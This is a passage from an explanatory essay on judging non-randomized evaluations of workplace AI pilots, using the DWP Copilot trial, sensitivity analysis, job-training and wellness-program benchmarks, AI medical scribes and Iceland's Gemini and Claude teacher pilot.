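The last control has a similar problem. DWP calls it "current experience with AI tools" in one place and "Prior AI Experience" in another. Current experience would include the months that license holders had just spent using Copilot. The problem matters less here because adding the control left the time estimate at 19 minutes and lowered the satisfaction estimate only from 0.58 to 0.56.

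The choice of controls makes less difference for satisfaction. Adjusting for users' recalled earlier interest lowers the estimate from 0.67 to 0.56. The lower figure is better if their memories are accurate, but it may be too low if happy users exaggerate their earlier interest, because the adjustment may then remove part of a real effect. In both estimates, license holders report satisfaction more than half a point higher than non-holders do.

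### What "19 minutes" means

DWP says that Copilot users saved an average of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported that staff had saved 19 minutes a day, which most readers would take to be the total. The estimates for the separate tasks suggest otherwise:

| Task | Estimated saving (minutes a day) |
|---|---|
| Searching for information or research | 26 |
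| Writing an email | 25 |
| Summarizing information or research | 24 |
| Producing or editing written materials | 20 |
| Scheduling meetings | 19 |
| Checking own writing | 17 |
| Data analysis or coding | 15 |
| Transcribing or summarizing meetings | 9 |
| **Sum** | **155** |
| **Average** | **19.4** |

The headline saving of 19 minutes is an average per task, not a daily total. DWP defines the measure as "a calculated average of the time spent per day across 8 routine tasks". Nor could 19 minutes be the total, because the saving on searching alone was 26 minutes and no other task showed an increase in time. By the same estimates, the total saving is 155 minutes a day.

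That total is not believable. It would be about a third of a seven-and-a-half-hour day, and it conflicts with the users' own estimates. When DWP asked how much time Copilot saved them per day, 27% said less than 30 minutes, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 30% said more than an hour. The cross-government trial's method of calculation gives an average of about 37 minutes. For the average to reach 155 minutes, the people in the top group would each have to save about seven and a half hours, their whole working day.

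Overlapping categories may explain part of the excess. Someone who spends half an hour writing and checking an email could count it under writing emails, producing written materials and checking their own writing, so a single saving would appear three times in the sum. Differences between the groups' jobs may also contribute. The survey measured time spent on each task, so a license holder whose job involves fewer emails would seem to have been made faster by Copilot.

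The differences in estimated savings between tasks also cast doubt on the comparison. Users in DWP's interviews most often found Copilot helpful for meeting notes, searching for information and summarizing documents. But the estimated saving is smallest for meeting notes, and it is 19 minutes for scheduling meetings. In the diaries at the Department for Business and Trade, Copilot saved no time on scheduling even before the adjustments. Scheduling is not a perfect negative control, because Copilot might help with it a little, but a saving twice as large as the one for meeting notes suggests that users and non-users differ in ways other than their use of Copilot. The low figure for meeting notes could also be misleading if Copilot led people to make notes of meetings that nobody would otherwise have recorded.

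DWP counted each banded answer as the lower limit of its band, so "15 to 30 minutes" became 15. This gives a cautious estimate of how long people spend on a task, but not of the difference between users and non-users. If the next band starts at 30, a user who spends 29 minutes and a non-user who spends 31 would appear to differ by 15 minutes, while a user who spends 16 minutes and a non-user who spends 29 would appear not to differ.

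So the 19 minutes can't be compared with the 26 minutes from the cross-government trial, which was a daily total. Multiplying the 19 minutes by the number of staff and working days wouldn't give a valid estimate of a rollout's benefit either. DWP describes its statistical estimates as generally more conservative than users' own, but when both are expressed in the same units, its estimate of the time saved is about four times as large as the users'.

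### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Job satisfaction is a better result to test further than the time estimate because its unit is clearer. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, so an effect of 0.56 is a little under half a standard deviation. But DWP could adjust only for what it asked about in its survey. Managers encouraged many users to apply and influenced who got a license, so staff who got on well with their managers may have been more likely to have one, and those staff may already have been happier at work.

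*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) describes the bias from omitting such a factor as its "impact times its imbalance". Suppose a good relationship with one's manager raises satisfaction by 0.8 points and is 25 percentage points more common among license holders than among otherwise similar staff. The bias is then 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 points, and the estimated effect of Copilot falls from 0.56 to 0.36. With the same imbalance, a good relationship could explain the whole effect only if it raised satisfaction by 2.24 points on a seven-point scale, which is hard to believe.

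This calculation requires specifying a particular confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett propose a summary figure, called the robustness value, for the many confounders that nobody has thought of. Anyone can calculate it from a published regression table. DWP's estimate is 0.56, with a 95% interval from 0.47 to 0.65, and the sample leaves about 4,200 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of respondents minus the number of controls.

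standard error = (0.65 − 0.47) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.046

*t* = 0.56 ÷ 0.046 ≈ 12.2

*f* = *t* ÷ √4,200 ≈ 0.188

robustness value = ½ × (√(*f*⁴ + 4*f*²) − *f*²) ≈ 0.17

After the analyst accounts for the existing controls, some variation remains in who has a license and in how satisfied people are. A hidden confounder that explained 17% of the remaining variation in both would be just strong enough to reduce the estimated effect to zero. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.41, so the confounder would need to be fairly strongly related to both.

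A weaker confounder could still greatly reduce the effect. The same formula with half the value of *f* shows that a confounder explaining about 9% of the remaining variation in both satisfaction and who has a license would cut the effect to 0.28. If a confounder explained all the remaining variation in satisfaction, it would need to explain only 3.4% of the remaining variation in who has a license to eliminate the effect.

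The *t*-value of 12.2 makes the result look more secure than it is. With ten times as many respondents and the same relationships between the variables, the *t*-value would be about 39, but the robustness value would still be 0.17.

Initial interest in Copilot, which DWP measured, provides a benchmark for the 17%. DWP reports that interest differed between the groups with a Cramér's V of 0.48, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. When one of the variables has only two values, such as having a license or not, the square of Cramér's V is the share of variation explained. Interest therefore explains 0.48² ≈ 23% of the variation in having a license, before accounting for other controls, which is more than the 17% robustness value. Another factor this strongly related to having a license would need to explain only about 12% of the remaining variation in satisfaction to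 eliminate the effect.

Interest itself was far weaker than that. Adding it lowered the satisfaction estimate from 0.67 to 0.58, which by Cinelli and Hazlett's formula means that interest explained only about 0.4% of the remaining variation in satisfaction. A hidden confounder would have to be about as strongly related to having a license as interest is, and far more strongly related to satisfaction. Morale might be related strongly enough to satisfaction, but probably not to who has a license.

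This makes it unlikely that confounding explains the entire difference in satisfaction, but the comparison with interest is only a rough guide. Cinelli and Hazlett warn that a hidden confounder can distort how strong the measured factors look. They simulated a treatment with no effect and a hidden confounder exactly as strong as a measured one. The regression gave an effect of 0.5. An informal comparison with the measured confounder suggested that adjusting for the hidden one would reduce this estimate only to 0.31, but it would actually reduce it to zero. They provide a formal version of the comparison, which DWP could run on its own data.

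They also decline to say what robustness value is high enough in general. They write that even 15% is hard to call "good news" in a study where nobody knows much about how people came to be treated. DWP knows that it gave out its licenses first come, first served and partly through managers and colleagues, but it doesn't know why some people applied early or why managers put certain people forward.

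Another form of sensitivity analysis, developed by Emily Oster, measures how much an estimate moves when controls are added and how much more of the outcome they explain. A stable estimate is reassuring only if the controls explain a good deal of the outcome, so the unchanged quality estimate at DWP, based on controls such as grade and age, is weak evidence by itself. Oster's method summarizes the result as how strong selection on hidden factors would have to be, relative to selection on the measured ones, to explain away the estimate. Cinelli and Hazlett argue that people often misread this ratio, because it also depends on how strongly each factor is related to the outcome. Paul Rosenbaum's method, for matched pairs, calculates how much more likely a hidden factor would have to make one member of a pair than the other to get the tool before the conclusion could change.

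None of these methods corrects a bad measure or a bad control. The same formula gives DWP's 19-minute estimate a robustness value of about 0.20, higher than for satisfaction, even though interest recalled afterward may have produced almost half of the 19 minutes. Most license holders badly wanted to keep Copilot when they answered, so part of the 0.56-point satisfaction estimate may reflect generous ratings rather than an effect of Copilot or a difference in who received it.

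## How well adjusted comparisons have matched randomized trials

A sensitivity analysis shows how much hidden bias would overturn a result, but not how much bias there is. Researchers can measure the bias only when they also have a reliable estimate of the true effect. In a within-study comparison, they estimate one program's effect twice, once with a randomized trial and once with an adjusted comparison of non-randomized groups, and treat the gap between the two estimates as the bias of the second.

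In the invented department, the raw comparison gave an effect of 3 reports and the lottery gave 1, so the raw comparison was biased by 2. Usually both estimates use the same people who got the program, so the bias depends only on the people who didn't get it. *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* (2019) makes this point about evaluations in schools.

Both estimates also contain chance error, so even a perfect method won't match the trial exactly. *Absolute and Relative Bias in Eight Common Observational Study Designs* (2021) sets its tolerance at 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to the 54th percentile.

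### Job training

The economist Robert LaLonde published the first well-known comparison of this kind in 1986. He used National Supported Work, an American program of the 1970s that gave people with very poor job prospects up to a year of training and then helped them find work. In the randomized trial, the program raised the 1978 earnings of the men he studied by $886. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with men from two national surveys and used economists' methods of the time to adjust for differences between the groups. Many of the resulting estimates were large and negative, which would mean that the program had lowered earnings. The estimates also varied widely, and testing how well each equation fitted the data did little to identify the better ones.

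Imbens and Xu (2024) retell this history and reanalyze the data in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The men in the surveys were a poor comparison group for the trainees. In 1975 the trainees earned about $3,000 on average, while the men in the two surveys earned about $14,000 and $19,000. Nearly three-quarters of the trainees had dropped out of high school, compared with less than a third of the men in the surveys.

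In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results. They used propensity scores to pick out the survey men who resembled the trainees, and their estimates came close to the trial's. But they dropped every trainee whose 1974 earnings were unknown, which left 62% of LaLonde's group. When Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd applied the newer methods to the original sample, those methods failed too.

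Imbens and Xu tried a range of modern methods on Dehejia and Wahba's sample, for which the estimate from the randomized trial is $1,794. With the first survey, the raw difference between trainees and men in the survey was −$8,497, but every adjusted estimate was positive and several were near $1,794. With the second survey, the raw difference was −$15,204 and the adjusted estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420.

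Dropping people who had no close counterpart in the other group improved the overlap and made the methods agree much better. This reduces precision less than one might expect. By the usual formula, keeping only 185 of the first survey's 15,922 men, one for each trainee, widens the margin of error by about 40%. But methods can agree and all be wrong. In LaLonde's original sample, improving the overlap also brought the estimates close together, and most of them were negative. So agreement among regression, matching and weighting in a pilot report is not evidence against hidden confounders.

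An analyst without a randomized trial can get some warning from a placebo test, a negative control that uses an outcome from before the program. Imbens and Xu used 1975 earnings. The randomized comparison correctly gave an estimate of roughly zero, but every adjusted comparison gave a large negative estimate, even with the survey that had worked well for 1978. This is not conclusive because 1975 earnings had to be left out of the controls for the test and may themselves be the missing confounder. Still, an analyst with only the survey data would have had good reason to distrust the 1978 estimate, even though it happened to be right.

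The department could run the same test if it had report counts from June as well as August. It would estimate the assistant's "effect" on August's reports, adjusting for June's, although nobody had the assistant until October. If that estimate was 0.8 reports, an estimate of 1 for October would be little evidence of a real effect.

Effects on particular kinds of people are even harder to estimate than averages. With the first survey, one method matched the trial's average well, but its estimates for different types of trainee ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial. A claim about which staff gained most from a pilot therefore needs stronger evidence than a claim about the average gain.

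### Students who chose their own training

The men in LaLonde's surveys lived in different places from the trainees and answered different questionnaires, so his comparison didn't isolate how well adjustment corrects for who joined. Shadish, Clark and Steiner (2008), in *Can Nonrandomized Experiments Yield Accurate Answers?*, removed those differences. They randomly split 445 psychology students into two experiments. In one, they randomly assigned students to 15 minutes of training in either mathematics or vocabulary, and in the other, they let students choose. Students in both experiments attended the same sessions and took the same tests.

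| Estimated gain from training | Mathematics (out of 18) | Vocabulary (out of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance decided | 4.01 | 8.25 |
| Students chose, no adjustment | 5.01 | 9.00 |
| Students chose, adjusted for sex, age, marital status and race | 4.84 | 8.77 |
| Students chose, adjusted by regression for a broad set of measures | 3.85 | 8.21 |

Adjusting for the broad set of variables removed 84% of the bias in mathematics and 94% in vocabulary, compared with 17% and 30% for the four demographic variables. The choice of variables mattered more than the method of adjustment, since ordinary regression did about as well as the best propensity score methods.

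The broad set included test scores from before the training, how much students liked mathematics, and whether they preferred literature. Skill in mathematics predicted the final score well but barely predicted which training students chose, while liking mathematics predicted both.

After the demographic adjustment, the two groups matched closely on sex, age, marital status and race, so the adjustment would also have looked adequate. The groups still differed on many characteristics that a less thorough researcher would not have measured.

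Conditions here were unusually favorable for adjustment. Almost nobody dropped out, both groups came from the same classes, and students chose between two kinds of training rather than whether to train at all. The bias before adjustment was also modest, and Shadish and colleagues found only borderline evidence that it was more than chance, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

### Facebook advertising

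Facebook's records offer a way to test whether enough data can make up for not asking people why they joined a pilot. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon and Moakler (2022) tried to reproduce the results of 663 large randomized experiments on advertisements by comparing users who saw an ad with users who did not. They had more than 5,000 facts about each user, more than most advertisers can get.

Adjusted comparisons could not reliably match the results of randomized trials of Facebook ads. For one group of outcomes, the median estimated increase from the ads was 83% with a machine-learning method and 173% with propensity score matching, so at least one of the methods was badly wrong. Facebook uses a complex, changing process to choose who sees an ad, and adjusting for thousands of facts about users did not remove the bias this created. An institution with rich usage logs faces a similar problem if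 it doesn't know why some people got the tool.

### The Illinois wellness program

The closest parallel to a voluntary staff pilot is the Illinois wellness program that Jones and colleagues studied, which assigned places by lottery. It offered a health screening, an online questionnaire about habits, and activities such as tai chi and weight management. Employees could take part during paid time and earn rewards of up to $350 in the first year. The participants are the 56% of admitted employees who completed both the screening and the questionnaire.

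The researchers first did what an evaluator without a lottery would do, and compared participants with colleagues who had the same offer and did not take it up. Then they used the lottery. They compared everyone who had the offer with everyone who did not, and scaled up the difference to allow for the people who ignored it:

effect on participants = difference made by the offer ÷ share who took part

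The offer changed gym visits by −0.062 a year, and −0.062 ÷ 0.56 is about −0.11 visits per participant. The table shows both approaches, with adjustments included in the last two columns. In the randomized comparison, the adjustments mainly improve precision.

| First-year outcome | Participants' lead before the program | Lead during the program | Lead after adjustment | Randomized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
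| Medical spending per month | −$115 | −$137 | −$104 | +$52 |
| Ran in a local race | +8.9 points | +5.9 points | +2.4 points | −1.1 points |
| Gym visits per year | +2.2 | +3.5 | +2.2 | +0.8 |
| Left the job | not applicable | −8.0 points | −6.3 points | −2.3 points |
| Sick days per year | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Had ever had a health screening | not reported | +7.3 points | +6.1 points | +5.6 points |
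| Said management prioritizes health and safety | not reported | −0.4 points | −0.7 points | +7.7 points |

(The race figures before the program cover three years of races, and the later ones cover a single year.)

In the randomized comparison, none of the effects on the first five outcomes in the table differed significantly from zero. An employer with only the adjusted comparison would have judged the program a success, because it appeared to save $104 a month for each participant, or about $1,250 a year, and cost $271. Participants also exercised more and were less likely to quit. But they already cost less to insure and were keener on running before the program existed.

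The researchers adjusted for this. A statistical procedure picked the most useful controls from earlier spending, earlier gym visits, a detailed survey about health and work, and combinations of these. The comparison group also worked for the same employer and had signed up for the same study. Yet adjustment closed only about a quarter of the gap in medical spending.

One likely reason is that baseline data stop when the program starts. An employee who fell ill in August could skip the September screening and have large medical bills until spring, and the records up to July would not have predicted it. Someone who resigned in August could not complete the screening either, and so counted as a non-participant who left. The same problem can arise when a pilot compares regular users of an assistant with occasional ones. A person who goes on sick leave in the third week writes few prompts and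 few reports, for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

Medical bills vary so much that the −$104 is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about −$225 to +$18. The local race is stronger evidence that the adjusted comparison failed. The comparison found a clear gain of 2.4 percentage points, but Jones and colleagues could rule out an effect of that size with 99% confidence.

The two approaches agreed on health screenings. The program gave people a screening, so the effect was direct and little else could have produced it.

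The last row shows the opposite error. The program improved people's opinion of management in the first year, but the comparison of participants with non-participants did not detect this. Perhaps employees who already thought less of management were more likely to join. Or perhaps the offer alone impressed people, including those who turned it down, so both groups' opinions rose and the difference between them stayed the same. If the second explanation is right, the 7.7-point estimate is also too high, because the scaling attributes the whole effect to participants. Before scaling, the difference between people with and without the offer was 5.0 points. An AI pilot could miss an effect in the same way if colleagues without licenses also benefit from better meeting notes.

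Jones and colleagues also compared their results with 112 earlier estimates of wellness programs' effects on medical spending and absence, and their confidence intervals ruled out 84% of them. Selection bias probably explains part of this, because their own non-random estimate for spending was in line with earlier ones. It can't be the only explanation, because the intervals also ruled out 21 of the 22 earlier estimates from randomized trials. Among the earlier studies for which they had enough information, results that were not statistically significant seemed only about a third as likely to be published as significant ones. Published AI pilots may be a similarly favorable sample.

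### Medical scribes

The closest match between a non-randomized study and a randomized trial of an AI assistant involves Abridge, which listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of volunteers in six American health systems before they got Abridge and 30 days after. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a trial at the University of Wisconsin that randomly assigned 66 practitioners to three waves.

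| | Volunteer pilot | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 263 | 66 |
| Survey completion | 60% | 99.7% |
| Work on notes or records outside hours | 10.8 minutes less per workday, from clinicians' estimates | About 11 minutes less per day, from the record system |
| Exhaustion | Burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% | High work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4% |

The savings outside working hours are almost the same, but this is limited evidence of agreement. The trial's 95% interval runs from no saving to 23 minutes, and the researchers calculated it after removing the most extreme 3% of observations, which data processing had distorted. The trial's firmer result is that practitioners spent about 20 minutes less per day on notes overall, with an interval from 15 to 26.

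In the trial, the exhaustion figures of 56.1% and 35.4% are 37 of all 66 practitioners and 23 of 65. They therefore appear to compare the same people before and after, as the pilot did, without using the random assignment. *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* also reported a fall, from 50.6% to 29.4%, among respondents in another pilot at Mass General Brigham in Boston. Because all three before-and-after comparisons agree, clinicians probably do report less exhaustion soon after getting a scribe, but these comparisons can't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

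Work exhaustion also decreased in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomized trial of two rival scribes with 238 physicians, which is better evidence for the fall in burnout. But when *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* pooled the studies of scribes, the range of effects on burnout expected in a new setting still included zero.

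The Abridge pilot had obvious weaknesses. Abridge sent the surveys in five of the six health systems, some of its staff co-wrote the paper, and the follow-up questions began with "With Abridge". Even so, the pilot's figure for time outside hours was roughly right. It compared clinicians with themselves over 30 days, which left little time for other changes. The Wisconsin trial also admitted only practitioners willing to use the software, so both studies estimate the effect on willing people and provide little evidence about clinicians who would rather not have a scribe.

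Other pairs of estimates agree less well. The saving announced at the launch of Aila, the lesson-planning assistant, was more than four times the saving later measured in the randomized trial.

### Testing a pilot report

Steiner (2011) concluded that adjustment is most credible when evaluators have reliably measured either the outcome before the program or the factors that directly determined who joined. The job-training studies support two further conditions, that the groups have overlapping characteristics and that the comparison group comes from the same setting. Readers can use the questions below to check for these conditions in any report that adjusts a comparison of users with non-users.

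| Question | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Did evaluators measure the outcome before anyone had the tool? | Several earlier months, measured in the same way | No baseline, or one month that may have been unusual |
| Do they know why people joined? | They asked everyone beforehand, or a written rule decided | They adjusted only for age, grade and the like |
| Where does the comparison group come from? | The same offices and months, with the same measures | Another organization, another year or a national survey |
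| Does each kind of user have counterparts without the tool? | The report shows the overlap and drops people who have none | A regression covers the gap |
| How did they define users? | Everyone who received the tool | Only people who kept using it |
| Did they run a placebo test? | An estimate near zero for a month before the tool arrived | No test, or a clear "effect" before the tool existed |

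The trial at the Department for Work and Pensions does badly on the first two questions because it had no baseline and measured interest in AI only afterward. Good answers make a large bias less likely but don't rule it out. The Illinois comparison had a baseline and a local comparison group, but its estimates were still wrong for participation in running races and probably for spending.

A remaining bias matters more when the effect is small. In the students' mathematics test, the raw bias was a quarter of the true effect, so even an unadjusted comparison would have correctly shown that the training worked. In the job-training data with the first survey, the raw bias was $10,291, nearly six times the effect. An adjustment that removed 90% of it would still leave a bias of about $1,030 and hide more than half of the $1,794 gain. In Illinois there was no detectable saving on medical bills,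 so almost any bias would have been misleading.

A non-randomized comparison can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose the department's assistant runs only on new laptops, and the IT office has been replacing laptops floor by floor. Access then depends on an employee's floor, which the department knows, and not on anyone's enthusiasm. Suppose a license pays for itself if it adds 0.2 reports a month, the adjusted estimate is 1 report, and placebo tests on three earlier months give −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. The bias would have to exceed 0.8 reports, four times the largest error in the placebo tests, to make the purchase a mistake. The director could reasonably renew the licenses without waiting for a trial. If the adjusted estimate were 0.3, a bias no larger than those in the placebo tests could reverse the decision.

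## Comparing products given to different groups

An institution choosing between two AI assistants may try both at once, giving each to different staff. If the two groups do different jobs, comparing the products is even harder than comparing users with non-users, because the two groups may have no similar people to compare.

### The Icelandic teacher pilot

In the fall of 2025, Iceland began a six-month pilot with two products. About 300 teachers in primary and lower secondary schools were to get Google's Gemini, and about 260 in upper secondary and vocational schools were to get Anthropic's Claude, according to *Iceland’s AI Pilot in Education*, from ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions. The pilot covered about 7% of teachers overall, with 5% in the lower schools and 14% in the upper ones. Participation was voluntary, and teachers could use the tools as much or as little as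 they liked. Training was optional, but they had to fill in a short survey every few weeks.

Iceland's education directorate led the pilot with the Icelandic Teachers' Union. Its stated purpose was to help teachers, counsellors and school leaders explore how AI might help with planning and teaching, before anyone decided whether schools should use such tools. Nobody presented it as a comparison of Gemini and Claude.

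Anthropic called its Iceland pilot "one of the world's first comprehensive national artificial intelligence education pilots" (Min, 2025, *Anthropic to bring its AI to hundreds of teachers in Iceland*). ETUCE objected that the company's press release suggested a nationwide move toward AI in education, when the pilot was small and experimental. The participants came from across Iceland but included only 7% of its teachers.

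As of early December 2026, neither the directorate nor the companies appear to have published any figures from the surveys. The Icelandic Teachers' Union's *Preparing Teachers for the Age of AI* lists some initial outcomes, including greater confidence with AI, closer collaboration between schools and a better understanding of ethical problems. It gives no numbers and does not compare the products.

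Decisions may be made before the figures are available. In October 2026 a government-appointed group made 69 proposals on AI, some of them for schools, according to Iceland Review's *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government* (2026). The pilot's results are also meant to inform partnerships in other countries, according to Digital Watch's *Claude arrives in Icelandic classrooms through national teacher pilot*. If the directorate publishes an average for each group, many readers will treat the gap between the averages as a ranking of the two products.

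### One gap, several explanations

Suppose teachers in the lower schools save 3 hours a week with product A, and teachers in the upper schools save 2 hours with product B. These figures are invented and are not estimates for Gemini or Claude.

The product effect is how much more the same teachers would save with A than with B. The school-level effect is how much more lower-school teachers would save than upper-school teachers if both had the same product. The survey shows only the sum of the two:

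gap in savings = product effect + school-level effect

3 − 2 = 1

Here are three ways to split that hour, with the savings each would imply:

| | Product effect | School-level effect | Lower schools with A | Lower schools with B (hidden) | Upper schools with A (hidden) | Upper schools with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| The products are equal | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
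| B is better | −1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

All three explanations fit the survey equally well, but each would justify a different purchase. If A is better, the ministry should consider buying it for everyone. If B is better, each upper-school teacher would lose an hour a week if the ministry bought A for everyone. If the products are equal, the ministry can buy the cheaper one. A bigger survey would not help the ministry choose between the explanations.

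The table is also based on the assumption that one product has the same advantage at both levels. But A might be better at making worksheets for young children, and B at checking physics problems. Perhaps B would save lower-school teachers only 2 hours, and A would save upper-school teachers only 1. Then each level already has the product that suits it, and it makes little sense to ask which is better overall.

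### Why regression cannot separate them

An analyst might try to separate the effects with an equation:

hours saved = *a* + *b* × (has product A) + *c* × (teaches in a lower school)

Everyone with product A teaches in a lower school and everyone with product B teaches in an upper one, so the two variables are identical. The data show only that *a* is 2 and that *b* + *c* is 1. Some statistical software drops one of the variables in this situation. If it drops the school level, it will report that product A saves an extra hour, perhaps with a narrow margin of error, even though that hour still includes any school-level effect.

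Overlap fails completely here. When all the lawyers in the hypothetical department volunteered, the analyst could leave them out and still compare everyone else. Doing the same in Iceland would leave nobody to compare. Participants in upper schools had no chance of getting Gemini, so there are no upper-school Gemini users to match with other participants or to weight more heavily.

Controlling for other characteristics does not restore the overlap. Teachers with equal experience and equal interest in AI would still teach at different levels. The closest available comparison is between teachers of the oldest lower secondary classes and teachers of the youngest upper secondary classes, because their pupils are almost the same age. But the type of school and the product both change between those classes. Using the ten hours a week that teachers in Northern Ireland reported saving with Gemini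 would not help either, because it would add differences between countries.

A baseline measurement would not solve the problem either, because it can correct for a lasting difference in how much time the two groups spend on planning, but not for a difference in how much any assistant would reduce that time.

### What else differs between the groups

School level comes with many other differences. Teachers of young children often cover most subjects with one class, while upper secondary teachers tend to specialize, and some teach a trade. An assistant might save far more time on a reading exercise than on a welding lesson.

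The share of teachers who joined was almost three times as high in the upper schools. If everyone who wanted a license got one, the 5% of lower-school teachers who joined may be unusually keen. If there were more applicants than licenses, the shares may reflect only how many licenses each company provided. The number of applicants at each level would help show which is true.

Training and support may have differed too. The chair of the upper secondary teachers' association told ETUCE that the Claude group had become an active learning community led by practicing teachers. A good group leader could help teachers save more time, whichever product they used.

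The products also fit differently into the software that schools already have. According to Google's *Transforming Nordic classrooms through responsible AI partnerships*, Google Classroom was already widespread in Iceland, and the lower-school teachers received Gemini along with NotebookLM, a Google tool for working with one's own documents. Their results would therefore describe the two tools together, and teachers who already used Google Classroom may have found them easier to start using.

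Both products can also change during a pilot. Courtney Allison of EdReports, an American nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, said that behind-the-scenes AI updates make it hard for schools to ensure that a product works (Apfel, *Study: EdTech Is Rushing AI Integration Before Proving It Works*, September 2026). A result from winter 2025 may not apply to the version that a school can buy a year later.

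Some of these differences matter less if they come with the product. If a supplier always provides the same training, a ministry can reasonably compare the two packages, training included. But a difference in pupils' ages still matters, because a ministry that buys Gemini for its upper schools will be using it with older pupils than the pilot did.

### How health agencies compare medicines

Agencies that decide which medicines to pay for often face a similar problem when they must choose between two drugs that nobody has tested against each other. Evaluators then make an indirect comparison, using results from each company's study of its own drug. Phillippo, Ades and colleagues (2017) explain when this can work in *Methods for Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons in Health Technology Appraisal*.

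In an anchored comparison, both studies include a group that received the same alternative, such as a placebo. Evaluators calculate how much better each drug did than the placebo in its own study, then compare those two differences. An unanchored comparison has no shared alternative, so evaluators compare the outcomes on the two drugs directly.

To see the difference, suppose that chance had decided which Icelandic participants got an assistant and which went without, and that everyone recorded their weekly planning hours:

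| | Without an assistant | With an assistant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower schools, product A | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Upper schools, product B | 8 | 6 | 2 |

An unanchored comparison would favor product B, because its users spent 6 hours on planning and product A's users spent 7. The groups without an assistant show that the lower-school teachers, who used product A, would have spent two more hours on planning anyway. An anchored comparison accounts for this difference and would favor product A, which saved 3 hours compared with 2 for product B.

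Phillippo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of characteristics that can differ between studies. A prognostic variable affects the outcome. For example, the number of lessons a teacher has to plan affects planning time. An effect modifier changes how much the assistant helps, as a teacher's subject might. Randomization within each study accounts for variables that are only prognostic, because they affect people with and without the assistant equally. An anchored comparison therefore needs to adjust only for effect modifiers that differ between the studies. An unanchored comparison has to account for all effect modifiers and prognostic variables, which Phillippo and colleagues describe as widely accepted to be very hard.

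Even with an anchored comparison, Iceland could not tell which product is better, because a product's effect could depend on school level. The control groups would confirm the savings of 3 and 2 hours, but all three explanations of the gap would remain possible.

The published descriptions of the Icelandic pilot mention no group without an assistant, so a comparison of its two products would be unanchored. If the surveys asked teachers how many hours they saved, each teacher would have to imagine the same week without the tool, and that imagined week would serve as the anchor. But teachers in the two groups may misjudge that week by different amounts.

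One popular way to adjust an indirect comparison is to reweight the people in one study until their average characteristics match those in the other. Suppose that 60 of the 300 teachers with product A had used AI before, or 20%, compared with 60% of those with product B. Each experienced teacher with product A would count as 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3 people, and each of the other 240 as 0.4 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. The group would then have the right mix, but it would depend heavily on those 60 people. The effective sample size shows how much information is left:

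(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

= (60 × 3 + 240 × 0.5)² ÷ (60 × 3² + 240 × 0.5²)

= 300² ÷ 600 = 150

After weighting, the 300 teachers provide about as much information as 150 unweighted teachers would. A small effective sample size is a sign that the groups have little in common. Weighting cannot match the groups on school level at all, because none of the teachers with product A work in upper schools and no weight can raise that share from 0% to 100%.

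Serret-Larmande, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Covariate Distribution and Positivity Violation*, tested this kind of weighting on simulated trials, for which they knew the right answer. Matching on averages performed well when the two populations overlapped only partly. But when they left out an important confounder, every method they tried gave substantially biased results, including one that used complete data on every individual.

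Their simulations also show that the better treatment can depend on who receives it. Treatment A's true advantage over treatment B was 0.68 units in one target population and −0.55 in another, although the treatments worked by the same rules in both. So even a perfect comparison in Iceland's lower schools might not apply to its upper schools.

Specialists disagree about how far to trust adjusted comparisons that have an anchor. European Union guidelines call them "often more suitable as an exploratory analysis". *Between Rigor and Relevance* calls this overcautious, because simulations have found less bias with adjustment than without it. Unanchored comparisons are trusted less. *Estimating marginal treatment effects from observational studies and indirect treatment comparisons* (2023) quotes guidance written for the British agency NICE in 2016 that describes their central assumption as "largely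 considered to be implausibly strong".

*Anchors Away* (2026), which discusses a method for unanchored comparisons, explains that when each study tests only one treatment, the data cannot separate the effect of the study from the effect of the treatment. Analysts therefore need an assumption, typically that, after adjustment, the people in both studies would have had the same results on the same treatment. In Iceland this would mean assuming that school level makes no difference once the analyst has accounted for everything else, but whether it makes a difference is what the ministry would need to find out.

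### What the Icelandic design can still show

The pilot can still provide information about each product where teachers used it. The directorate can find out which tasks upper secondary teachers gave to Claude, which answers they had to correct, and why some of them stopped using it. It can do the same for Gemini in the lower schools. It can also compare teachers who have the same product. The upper secondary group ranged from AI experts to complete beginners, so the surveys could show whether beginners ran into different problems.

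Problems with Icelandic are an example. Relatively few people speak the language, and a product that writes excellent English may still make grammatical mistakes in Icelandic. Anthropic says that Claude supports Icelandic, according to Min, and the Directorate of Education and School Services' *AI Pilot Project* page has a separate heading for Icelandic language and culture. The directorate could estimate how often each product makes such mistakes by having Icelandic teachers check a random sample of worksheets from each group. It should not rank the two products by their error rates, though, because a story for seven-year-olds and a chemistry exam require different Icelandic.

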